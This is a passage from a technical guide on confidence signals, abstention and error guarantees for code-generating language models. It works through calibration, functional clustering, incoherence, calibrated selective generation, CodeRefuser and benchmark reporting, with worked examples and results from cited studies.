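The first signal, an example from Yona and colleagues, is right on average but gives no basis for choosing between answers. With the second, a cut-off between 0.98 and 0.99 would release all six correct answers and nothing else, but anyone who took its values literally would release every answer.

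The first signal does better on the Brier score, a common measure of confidence values, with 0.24 against 0.38 for the second. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that the score reflects both calibration and ranking, so an improvement in it doesn't show which of the two improved.

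Correcting a signal's values doesn't change the curve if the order stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one number, made the classifiers better calibrated but left the excess area largely unchanged. It can change the order, but only slightly. Combining five separately trained networks reduced the excess area the most, because it reordered the answers. Some corrections make ranking worse, such as one that sorts confidence values into a few bins and creates ties by giving every answer in a bin the same value.

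The confidence signal that ranks answers best may not be the best calibrated. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found a consistent trade-off between ranking, measured by AUROC, and calibration among the methods it compared. An evaluator who wants to apply a 75% threshold directly to a model's stated confidence needs calibration, but good ranking is enough if the evaluator chooses the cut-off from results on earlier tasks.

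### Comparing two systems at the same point

Model D lowered its selective error rate from 21% to 5% just by answering less often. Yona and colleagues argue that many claimed reductions in hallucination are this kind of move along an existing curve. They ask researchers to show that a new method gives more correct answers at the same error rate.

Model B from the earlier examples solved 120 of 200 tasks when it had to answer all of them. The next table compares two invented confidence signals for those 200 answers.

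| Coverage | Signal X: wrong answers | Signal Y: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 of 50 (2%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| 50% | 15 of 100 (15%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| 75% | 42 of 150 (28%) | 36 of 150 (24%) |
| 100% | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Comparing signals at equal coverage suits a user who needs a fixed number of programs. Signal X is better at 25% coverage, and Signal Y is better at 50% and 75%. Model B's own refusals give only one point, but it can be compared in the same way. The model declined 50 tasks and got 40 of the other 150 wrong, or 27%. At that coverage (75%), its own decisions were slightly better than Signal X and worse than Signal Y.

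Comparing signals at the same selective error rate suits a user who has a limit on errors. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, compares signals by the coverage they allow at a given target error rate. If the user can choose only among the four cut-offs in the table, a 5% limit allows 25% coverage with Signal X and none with Signal Y. A 12% limit allows 25% with Signal X and 50% with Signal Y.

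The four error rates average 21.25% for Signal X and 21.5% for Signal Y, so a user judging only by these averages would see little reason to prefer either signal.

Matching isn't necessary if one system is better on both measures. Terven and colleagues compared two ways of filtering the open model Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. The first used the model's own calibrated judgement of whether each answer was correct, and the second used a separately trained selector. Averaged over two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the selective error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Correct answers therefore rose from about 16% to 26% of all questions, while wrong ones stayed between 4% and 5%. On a second set of questions, the selector still beat the first filter but scored worse than declining everything.

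### Good averages and missed targets

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether signals that perform well on average are also reliable at low error rates. They used three sets of general and medical questions and four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One signal, semantic entropy, samples ten answers to a question and measures how much their meanings vary. It fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, because the answers then don't vary. Another signal, a correctness probe, is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. It needs training on questions with known answers.

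For target error rates from 5% to 30%, Phillips and colleagues chose a cut-off on one set of questions and measured the actual selective error rate on another. The last column below shows the average difference between the actual rate and the target, in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Signal | AUROC | Excess AURC | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.752 | 0.170 | 21.5 |
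| | Correctness probe | 0.752 | 0.161 | 7.4 |
| | Both combined | 0.785 | 0.138 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, BioASQ (biomedical) | Semantic entropy | 0.717 | 0.210 | 19.7 |
| | Correctness probe | 0.709 | 0.201 | 38.9 |
| | Both combined | 0.722 | 0.202 | 38.9 |

For Gemma, semantic entropy and the probe have the same AUROC and nearly the same excess area, but semantic entropy misses the target by three times as much. For Qwen, adding the probe to semantic entropy slightly improves AUROC and excess area but doubles the miss. Across all 12 combinations of model and questions, adding the probe reduces the miss in only five. It reduces the excess area in seven, but the miss grows in three of those.

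The clearest failure at low target error rates occurred with Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions. Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of the seven signals tested, 0.81, but some of the answers that the entropy-based signals ranked as safest were wrong. With those signals, the model therefore couldn't reach a selective error rate of 15% without declining almost every question. Adding the probe lowered the AUROC to 0.79 but made lower error rates possible.

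The individual figures are uncertain. Each test set had only 150 questions, and when Phillips and colleagues resampled them, Gemma's miss of 21.5 points had a standard deviation of about 15. A large miss can also mean that a system was too cautious, because they count a system that declines every question as if it had the model's full error rate. At 20% coverage, a system answers only 30 of the 150 questions, so a 5% error rate would be one or two wrong answers. Checking a low target error rate on a code benchmark therefore takes many more tasks than comparing two areas under the curve.

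## Confidence signals and error guarantees for generated code

Generated programs offer a confidence signal that factual answers don't, because a computer can run them. If ten sampled programs for a task all return the same outputs when run on the same inputs, the model is more likely to have solved the task than if they return ten different ones. Comparing outputs doesn't require knowing the right output, so it also works on new tasks without tests.

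HonestCoder, an early system from 2024, compared programs without running them. Li and colleagues sampled 20 programs per task and averaged four kinds of similarity between them: wording, syntax, the flow of data between variables, and the numerical representation a language model gives each program. As with older grading methods that compared text, programs that look similar can behave differently. Changing `<` to `<=` barely alters a program but may change its output, so later methods run the programs.

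### Grouping programs that behave alike

The usual method has four steps.

1. Sample many programs for the task.
2. Generate test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input, and group the programs whose outputs are all identical.
4. Take the largest group's share of the programs as the confidence. If it reaches a cut-off, release a program from that group, and otherwise decline.

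The table applies this to the bill-splitting task, with three people and three inputs. Each set is an invented sample of ten programs.

| Behaviour | 900 cents | 1,000 cents | 200 cents | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First people pay the extra cents (correct) | 300, 300, 300 | 334, 333, 333 | 67, 67, 66 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Last people pay the extra cents (correct) | 300, 300, 300 | 333, 333, 334 | 66, 67, 67 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
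| Rounds every share (wrong) | 300, 300, 300 | 333, 333, 333 | 67, 67, 67 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Drops the extra cents (wrong) | 300, 300, 300 | 333, 333, 333 | 66, 66, 66 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | | | | 60% | 70% | 40% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the system releases a correct program from Set 1. It also releases the rounding program from Set 2, where seven of the ten samples make the same mistake. No cut-off would accept Set 1 and reject Set 2, because the wrong program has the higher confidence. In Set 3, eight of the ten programs are correct, but they fall into two groups because the task doesn't say who pays the extra cents, so the system declines.

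Confidence also depends on the inputs used to compare programs. All four behaviours give the same result for 900 cents, so with that input alone every set would have a confidence of 100%. If two programs differ on a share d of inputs, the chance that m randomly chosen inputs all miss the difference is (1 − d)^m. For a difference on 5% of inputs, that chance is 60% with 10 inputs and 0.6% with 100. Inputs written by a language model aren't random, though, and may leave out the same unusual cases that its programs handle badly.

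### Functional clustering on LiveCodeBench

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, tested this method on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. They sampled 50 programs per problem from each of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and used GPT-4o to write the inputs. They dropped seven of the 219 problems because these accept several outputs, as the bill-splitting task does.

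On the remaining 212 problems, a randomly chosen program was wrong about 65% of the time. Always releasing a program from the largest group reduced this to 49%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe report that with a cut-off of about 34%, the error rate of the released answers fell to 2%, with 36.8% of the problems solved. With a cut-off of 57%, the system answered 33 problems (15.6%) and made no errors.

The 2% is probably a share of all the problems, not of the answers. At an intermediate cut-off, the paper reports a 1% error rate with 54 problems solved, but one error among 55 answers would already be 1.8%. If the 2% also refers to all 212 problems, it allows four wrong answers, which is a selective error rate of about 5%, still far below 65%.

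The zero error rate is also less certain than it looks, because Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the cut-offs on the same problems they used to measure the errors. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, 33 correct answers out of 33 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true selective error rate of up to 9%. The error-free cut-off also depends on using two models. Each supplied half the programs, so a group can reach 57% only if it contains programs from both.

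The method does not have to lower the pass rate. For each of five models, Ravuri and Amarasinghe set the cut-off so that the system solved as many problems as picking one program at random would. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Pass rate | Overall error rate, one program | Overall error rate, clustering | Selective error rate, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 32% | 12% | 15% |
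| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 34% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46% | 54% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 4% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 78% | 12% | 36% |

Ravuri and Amarasinghe call GPT-4o the clear winner because it has the lowest overall error rate. Its lead over GPT-4.1 is much smaller on the selective error rate, and GPT-4.1 solves nearly twice as many problems. All five models are old by late 2026, but the method requires only a model's outputs, so an evaluator can apply it unchanged to newer models.

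The paper also proves that false acceptances become exponentially rarer as the number of samples grows. With 100 samples, its formula gives less than a 0.03% chance that a group with a true share of 37% would reach a cut-off of 57% by luck. But this bound covers only the sampling error in the group's share. If a model writes the rounding program 70% of the time, more samples will only bring the measured share closer to 70%.

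### When the samples agree on a mistake

Most of the confident errors came from misread descriptions and wrong algorithms. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe removed 14 LiveCodeBench problems on which the programs did not account for a constraint and 17 on which they used an invalid algorithm, the share of problems the system could solve without any error rose from 15.6% to 43%. A user can't remove such problems in advance, but the change shows how much coverage the system loses by avoiding these errors.

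GPT-4o produced wrong programs with high confidence on four HumanEval tasks. The thesis version, Ravuri (2025), *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, prints all four. One task is to evaluate an arithmetic expression built from a list of numbers and a list of operators. The description includes the example 2 + 3 × 4 − 5 = 9, which requires doing the multiplication first, since working from left to right would give 15. After Ravuri added a sentence about the order of operations, the model solved the task with high confidence, and similar additions fixed the other three. However, Ravuri already knew which reading the tests required when writing the additions.

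Using several models can expose some of these mistakes. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program must read a list backwards until it has found every number from 1 to k, then report how many items it read. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 and k = 2, the answer is 4. Three programs from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, counted only the items between 1 and k, which would give 2. They behaved alike, so Qwen3-8B looked certain. Programs from another small model, GLM4-9B, were also wrong but in a different way, so the combined sample showed disagreement.

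Wei and colleagues measured how often wrong programs behave the same way. They sampled six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at the problems on which at least three were wrong. At least five of the six shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of those problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, groups that large appeared in only 6%. Part of this drop occurs because a group of five must now include programs from both models. Mixing models can also shrink the group of correct programs, which can't exceed half the sample if only one model can solve the problem.

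Wei and colleagues then used semantic entropy as the confidence signal. They grouped programs by their outputs, so the entropy is zero if all the programs fall into one group and rises as they spread over more groups. They compared 12 programs from one model with six from each of two models. The table shows correct answer retention, the share of correct programs the system releases, when the entropy cut-off stops 95% of the wrong ones.

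| Model | Second model | Retention, one model | Retention, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 48.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.5% | 60.4% |

Some of the gain may come from better programs rather than a better signal, because the system with two models also chooses its answer from a different pool of programs. For the larger gpt-oss-120B, adding a second model didn't improve the signal, and the correlation between entropy and correctness stayed at about −0.67.

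A system that stops 95% of wrong programs can still have an error rate well above 5% among the programs it releases. Suppose a model fails 80 of 100 tasks, and the system releases 5% of the failures and 49% of the successes. The user gets 4 wrong programs and about 10 correct ones, a selective error rate of 29%.

Declining can also mean passing the task to a larger model instead of refusing the user. Wei and colleagues had two small models try each problem first, and used a model with 480 billion parameters only if the small models failed the problem's public tests too often or disagreed too much. This system solved 86.1% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for the best method using the large model alone, and needed about a third of the computation.

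### Measuring how much the programs disagree

The largest group's share ignores how different the other programs are. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measure disagreement directly. Incoherence is the probability that two programs sampled for the same task give different outputs on a random input. If they differ, at least one is wrong, so the probability of disagreement can't exceed the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong. Since both have the same error rate,

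error rate ≥ incoherence ÷ 2

The error rate is the chance that a random program gives a wrong output on a random input. If we treat the shares in Set 2 above as true probabilities, two random programs differ 26% of the time, so at least 13% of outputs are wrong. The actual error rate is 53%, because most of the programs share a mistake. Incoherence can therefore prove that a model makes errors on a task, but low incoherence doesn't prove that it makes few.

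The proof also assumes that each input has only one correct output. Set 3 violates this assumption because both ways of assigning the extra cents are correct. Its incoherence is 43%, which would imply that at least 21% of outputs are wrong, but only 13% are.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task. At least two programs disagreed on 66% of the HumanEval tasks with errors and 69% of those in MBPP. Increasing the sample to 50 programs raised detection by eight percentage points. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by pass@1, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.92. But any filter based on disagreement would miss the roughly one-third of tasks with errors where the programs all agreed.

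He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, instead measure how far the other programs are from the one the user would see. For each other group, they multiply its share of the sample by the share of inputs on which its outputs differ from the main group's, then add up the results. They weight crashes separately. In Set 1, the other 40% of programs all differ from the main group on two of the three inputs, so the score is 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.27. In Set 2, the score is 0.17. A lower score means more confidence, so the shared mistake in Set 2 still looks safer than the correct program in Set 1.

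On average, though, the signal ranks programs well. He and colleagues sampled ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and ran them on ten inputs. The table shows the AUROC of three signals. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.

| Model | pass@1 | Semantic distance | Incoherence | HonestCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.844 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
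| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.646 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.739 |

He and colleagues also tested a second version of their score, which averages the distance over all pairs of programs. Apart from the weights for crashes, this version is exactly half of incoherence as Valentin and colleagues define it, so the two should rank tasks almost identically. Yet its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.83, which differs from the result for incoherence. The gap is therefore more likely to come from how He and colleagues ran the older method than from the use of distance. HonestCoder's results are also identical for the two OpenAI models on all three measures in the paper, which may be a copying error.

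Semantic distance takes little compute. With only three programs and three inputs, the whole process took about two seconds per task, and the AUROC for GPT-4o mini was still 0.783. But for the main results, He and colleagues created the inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs, which a real user wouldn't have. When they generated inputs from scratch, the AUROC for GPT-4o mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. It was 0.668 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks have side effects. Those tasks also often have several valid outputs, so He and colleagues had to group programs by which requirements they met.

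### Choosing a cut-off that holds on new tasks

A confidence signal only ranks the answers. To guarantee a limit on the error rate, an evaluator needs calibration tasks, which have trusted tests and are not used in the final measurement. The evaluator runs the system on these tasks, counts the errors at a given cut-off, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

Suppose the target is a selective error rate of at most 10%, with 90% confidence, and there are 200 calibration tasks. The table gives invented results for three cut-offs. Its error limits come from the binomial distribution, which describes how many errors to expect by chance.

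| Cut-off | Answers | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit, one cut-off fixed in advance | Upper limit, choosing among three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0 | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 40% | 140 | 13 | 9% | 13% | 15% |

All three observed rates are below 10%, but the 40% cut-off fails because 13 errors in 140 answers could easily come from a system with a true rate above the target. The 60% cut-off passes only if the evaluator chose it before seeing the results, because testing three cut-offs makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides the allowed 10% chance of failure by three, which raises every limit. Only the 80% cut-off then passes, and coverage falls from 50% to 20%. More calibration tasks would narrow the gap between the observed rates and the limits.

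### Selective generation with fuzz-generated tests

Jeong and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to the selective error rate in *Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation* (ICML 2026). Their method has four steps.

1. Generate a program for each calibration task and label it with fuzz-generated tests.
2. Score each program by the average log-probability that the model gave to its tokens. Other confidence signals would also work.
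3. For a given cut-off, calculate the upper limit on the error rate of the released programs, corrected for the number of cut-offs the search will try. Add an allowance, 5 percentage points by default, for wrong programs that the tests label correct.
4. Find the lowest cut-off at which the total is within the target.

For at least 90% of possible calibration sets, the selective error rate on new tasks stays below the calculated limit. This guarantee holds however poor the confidence signal is, but with a poor signal there may be no cut-off whose limit meets the target. The method then returns the cut-off with the lowest limit it can find, even though that limit is above the target, so an evaluator has to report the limit achieved.

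The table shows results averaged over random splits, each using 80% of the tasks for calibration and 20% for testing. Mercury is another set of programming problems.

| Model and tasks | Target | Error rate without declining | Selective error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
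| GPT-4o, Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4.1, APPS in C++ | 30% | 38.2% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4.1, APPS in Perl | 30% | 45.3% | 20.7% | 18.6% |

On APPS, the method halved GPT-4o's error rate, but it also cut the pass rate from 57% to 26%, so users lost more than half of the correct programs. On MBPP and Mercury, GPT-4o already met the target, and the method declined almost nothing.

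GPT-4o was wrong on 21% of HumanEval tasks, well within the 30% target, yet the method declined most of them because the benchmark is small. With 80% of HumanEval's 164 tasks used for calibration, an observed error rate of 21% would give an upper limit of about 35%, including the allowance, so the method couldn't rule out that answering every task would exceed the target.

Under the lenient standard described earlier, a program is "correct" if it gives the right output on at least 65% of inputs. The guarantee for APPS is therefore that at most 30% of released programs fail on more than 35% of inputs. A stricter standard would probably reduce coverage further.

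### What CodeRefuser guarantees

Zhou and colleagues' system, CodeRefuser, also sets its cut-offs on calibration tasks but limits a different quantity. For each task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases, and CodeRefuser groups the programs by their outputs. It declines if no group is large enough or, in another version, if the semantic entropy is too high.

Before grouping programs, CodeRefuser removes tests that are probably invalid, which it identifies by checking whether many programs crash or the outputs vary widely. For example, if the task is to calculate the nth Fibonacci number and a test uses n = −1, one correct program might report an error, another might return 0 and a third might never stop, so they would land in different groups. On HumanEval, the filter raised Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's abstention precision, the share of refusals that were justified, from 44% to 73%. A refusal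 counts as justified if the model would probably fail the task in repeated attempts. The filter could also remove valid tests that are difficult enough to make outputs vary.

Zhou and colleagues calibrate with H@k, the probability that k sampled programs all fail, using k = 3. They define a task's risk as H@3 if the system answers and zero if it declines. CodeRefuser tests many combinations of cut-offs and keeps those with an average risk of at most 0.2, with 90% confidence.

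Because declined tasks count as zero, this average is over all tasks. The limit for answered tasks is weaker:

average H@3 on answered tasks ≤ 0.2 ÷ coverage

At 70% coverage, all three programs could fail on up to 29% of the answered tasks on average, and at 40% coverage on up to 50%. At 20% coverage or less, the guarantee doesn't limit errors on the answered tasks at all, because the average risk over all tasks would be no more than 0.2 even if every program for every answered task were wrong.

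In one of the paper's comparisons, which used Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP, CodeRefuser had to decline about 30% of the tasks to meet the 0.2 limit, while a rule based on perplexity (how improbable the model rates its own text) had to decline over 80%. Any rule that declines 80% of the tasks meets this limit, even if it chooses them at random. The perplexity rule therefore met the limit only by declining so many tasks that it didn't matter which ones it chose.

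Zhou and colleagues also state a stronger result, that with 90% probability any given new task will either have an H@3 of at most 0.2 or be declined. This doesn't follow from a limit on the average. If a system answers every task, and H@3 is 1 on a fifth of them and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.2, but 20% of the tasks exceed 0.2 and the stronger result allows only 10%. In the HumanEval experiment, the risk was below the tolerance for more than 90% of the tasks. This is an encouraging observation but not a guarantee, and it presumably includes declined tasks, whose risk is zero by definition.

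The guarantee also applies to three programs together, while a user may see only one. If each program for a task has a 58% chance of failing, the chance that three independent ones all fail is 0.58³, or just under 0.2. The task would be within the tolerance even though a single program would fail more often than not.

| Method | What it limits | Tasks in the average | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
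| Functional clustering | The chance that sampling luck lifts a small group over the cut-off | None, the limit is for one task | A large group can be wrong |
| Incoherence | The lowest possible error rate | None, the limit is for one task | The true error rate can be much higher |
| Selective generation | The share of released programs that are wrong | Answered tasks | Programs can fail on up to 35% of inputs and count as correct |
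| CodeRefuser | The chance that three programs all fail | All tasks, with declined ones as zero | Most answers can be wrong if coverage is low |

Selective generation gives the most direct guarantee on how often a released program is wrong, which is what most users want to know. An evaluator might improve coverage by combining selective generation's calibration with any of the signals based on running code.

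### When new tasks differ or the tests are wrong

Both calibrated guarantees assume that new tasks are drawn at random from the same source as the calibration tasks. Suppose that at a fixed cut-off a system answers 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard tasks, and that 4% of its answers to easy tasks and 40% of its answers to hard tasks are wrong. If the calibration tasks are half easy and half hard, its selective error rate on them is 11%. If a developer then uses it on work where 90% of the tasks are hard, the rate rises to 29% with the same model and cut-off.

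Zhou and colleagues tested a milder change by calibrating CodeRefuser on MBPP and using it on HumanEval. They report no significant decline, but the results varied by model. In the version that uses the largest group's share, abstention precision fell from 72% to 67% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 73% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder, stayed at about 92% for CodeLlama, and rose from 61% to 72% for WizardCoder. If two introductory benchmarks can differ this much, a company should calibrate on its own tasks and recalibrate whenever it changes the model.

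Calibrating on a public benchmark can also set the cut-off too low. If the solutions were in the model's training data, the model will make fewer errors on the calibration tasks than on new ones.

The guarantees also depend on the accuracy of the labels. If the calibration tests pass a quarter of all wrong programs and never fail a correct one, a system that meets a 10% limit according to those tests could have a true selective error rate of 13%. Jeong and colleagues' allowance covers the chance that a finite number of fuzz tests gives a misleading result, but not a faulty reference solution or a fuzzer that rarely produces the inputs that matter in use. Tests that fail correct programs make the system decline more than it needs to.

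### Filters for real bug fixes

The methods that run code are hardest to apply to real software, where a fix may change several files and two good patches may behave differently. A language model can filter the patches instead. *Abstain and Validate* studies this approach for program repair at Google, using two filters like those in BouncerBench.

An evaluator can calculate an error limit for such filters in the same way. When Mathews and Nagappan combined their two filters, 142 of the 333 patches that got through (43%) were wrong. If the filters had been fixed in advance, the upper limit at 90% confidence would be about 46%. Statistical uncertainty adds only three points with this many patches, so lowering the limit would depend more on better filters or a stricter cut-off than on more data. The limit would apply only to similar bugs and to patches from similar repair systems.

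## Reporting the results for a code generation benchmark

The most important numbers in a report are the counts of correct, wrong and declined tasks, because readers can calculate every rate and the score at any penalty from them. Readers also need the prompt and the labelling rules, which can change the counts, and the amount of compute used, since more compute can improve the result.

### A reporting table for Model B

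Model B solved 110 of 200 solvable tasks, failed 40 and declined 50. To fill in the rest of its report, suppose it also attempted 40 impossible tasks and 40 easy controls, each made by slightly editing an impossible task.

| Tasks | Measure | Model B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 solvable | Correct, wrong, declined | 110, 40, 50 | |
| | Pass rate | 55% | 48% to 62% |
| | Coverage | 75% | 68% to 81% |
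| | Selective error rate | 27% | 20% to 34% |
| | Overall error rate | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| | Points per 100 tasks, L = 1 | 35 | 24 to 46 |
| | Points per 100 tasks, L = 3 | −5 | −26 to 16 |
| | Points per 100 tasks, L = 9 | −125 | −179 to −71 |
| 40 impossible | Declined (recall) | 26 (65%) | 48% to 79% |
| | Ungrounded code | 10 (25%) | 13% to 41% |
| | Another sound response | 4 (10%) | 3% to 24% |
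| 40 easy controls | Declined (over-refusal) | 1 (2.5%) | 0.1% to 13% |

The second half of the report describes how the evaluator got these numbers.

| Condition | Entry for Model B |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, default settings, one run, no tools |
| Prompt | The task, then "If you can't solve this, reply only with: I can't solve this." No scoring rule |
| Correct | The program passes every hidden test |
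| Wrong | Any other program, with or without a warning, plus 3 responses that hit the token limit |
| Declined | No program and a clear statement, including 4 clarifying questions |
| Labelling | A script ran the tests and found empty responses. A language model labelled the rest, and a person checked 100 of its labels |
| Confidence cut-off | None |
| Cost of the solvable tasks | $30 in total, $0.15 per task, $0.27 per correct program |

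If the evaluator also runs the model with stated penalties, each run needs its own column of counts. At a penalty of 3, the interval includes zero, so 200 tasks are too few to tell whether using Model B is better than declining every task.

Without separate rows for the impossible tasks, Model B's pass rate would fall from 55% to 46%, and its abstention rate would rise from 25% to 32%. Ordinary benchmarks may contain unlabelled impossible tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible, and OpenAI's later audit found flaws in at least 16%. An evaluator who finds such tasks should move them to separate rows for every model, ideally before seeing any results.

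The cost per correct program is often more informative than the cost per task, because a system that declines often can look cheap per task and still be expensive per correct program. Snorkel AI (2026) lists the average cost of output tokens on its coding leaderboard, next to a "tasteful solve rate". Claude Opus 4.7 cost $2.53 per task and solved 18.1%, or about $14 per solved task. Kimi K3 cost $0.84 and solved 20.2%, or about $4.20 per solved task, and MiniMax M3 cost $0.09 and solved 21.1%, or about $0.43. Extra runs also raise the total cost. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their experiment with SimpleQA, whose questions need only a short answer.

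### What a forced-answer run adds

The table shows how often Model B declined, but not how it would have done on those 50 tasks if it had answered. In the earlier examples, it solved 10 of them when it had to answer. Programs vary from run to run, so suppose a new forced-answer run gives 12 correct programs and 38 wrong ones. In that case, declining prevented 38 wrong programs but also lost 12 correct ones.

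With an error penalty of L, declining avoided 38 × L points in penalties but gave up 12 points for correct answers. Declining therefore raises the score if L is above 12/38, or about 0.32, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.24. This threshold equals the share of declined tasks that the model could solve, 12/50, so an evaluator can read it directly from the forced-answer run. The next table assumes that the model's other 150 answers stay the same.

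| Penalty L | Threshold t | Points per 100 tasks, declining 50 | Points per 100 tasks, answering all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 53 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 35 | 22 |
| 3 | 75% | −5 | −56 |

Model B got 73% of its answered tasks right and only 24% of its declined ones, so it mostly declined tasks it would have failed. If it had declined at random, the two figures would be about equal. The 24% comes from only 50 tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 13% to 38%. Declining was clearly better than answering at a threshold of 50%, but we can't tell whether it was better at a threshold of 30%, which falls inside the interval.

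In a comparison by Kalai and colleagues on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made almost ten new errors for each new correct answer when it guessed. Its default behavior of declining more often therefore scored better than guessing at any threshold above about 9%. That figure comes from net changes over the whole benchmark, so it also reflects questions that the model answered in both runs, but correctly in only one. Even when guessing, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions, and an evaluator should report such refusals.

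The forced-answer results need their own column. Model B has a pass rate of 61% when it must answer and an overall error rate of 20% when it may decline. A company that advertised those two numbers together would be describing performance that the model doesn't achieve in either setting.

### How pass@k hides errors and punishes declining

If each program independently has a probability p of being correct, the formula for pass@k simplifies to

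pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each program a model writes for a problem has a 30% chance of being right, pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. On average, seven of the ten programs are wrong, but the score would be the same if the model had declined to write them.

| Each sample: correct, wrong, declined | pass@1 | pass@10 | Wrong programs in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 70%, 0% | 30% | 97% | 7 |
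| 30%, 0%, 70% | 30% | 97% | 0 |
| 10%, 90%, 0% | 10% | 65% | 9 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first two rows have identical scores, although the first model writes seven wrong programs and the second writes none. In the last two rows, a model that always declines a hard task scores zero, while one that guesses with a 10% chance of success scores 65% and leaves the user nine wrong programs to sort through. A larger k increases this incentive to guess.

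Snorkel AI's leaderboard has added pass@3 and pass^3. Pass^3 is usually defined as the probability that all three attempts succeed. If a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts, pass@3 is 66% and pass^3 is 3%, so comparing the two reveals unreliable models. But pass^3 counts a refusal as a failure, just like a wrong program, so a report that includes either metric should also give the average number of wrong programs per task.

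### Declining a task, a sample or a patch

Zhou and colleagues distinguish declining a task from rejecting a sample. A model should decline a task that it is unlikely to solve even with many attempts. A sample is a single program, which may be wrong even if the next one is right. To decide which tasks a model should decline, they generate 256 programs per task and test them all.

The scoring should match what the user receives, because whether to decline a task and whether to withhold a single program can have different right answers. With ten independent attempts, a model that is right 30% of the time has only a 3% chance of failing every time, so it shouldn't decline the task. But if the user will see one program and the confidence threshold is 50%, the model should withhold a program with a 30% chance of being correct.

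- If the system returns one response, label only that response. Drafts that it discarded along the way count toward the cost, not the errors.
- If the evaluator samples several separate responses to estimate how one would do, label each and take the shares. A task with 3 correct, 5 wrong and 2 declined samples adds 0.3 to C, 0.5 to W and 0.2 to A.
- If the system returns several programs for the user's tests to choose from, the task is correct if any program passes, declined if there are no programs, and otherwise wrong. Report the number of wrong programs too.

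Agents that work on a software project add another difficulty, because they may finish without submitting a patch. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists several outcomes that the leaderboard groups together as failures. An evaluator can map these outcomes to the three labels as follows.

| Outcome in SWE-bench's results | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The required tests passed | Correct |
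| Unresolved | The tests ran but didn't pass | Wrong |
| Empty patch | There was nothing to test | Declined if the agent said it had no fix, otherwise wrong |
| Error | The patch didn't apply, the test environment didn't start or the run timed out | Wrong if the patch was at fault, otherwise run the test again |
| Incomplete | The evaluator supplied no prediction for the task | Check the agent's log |

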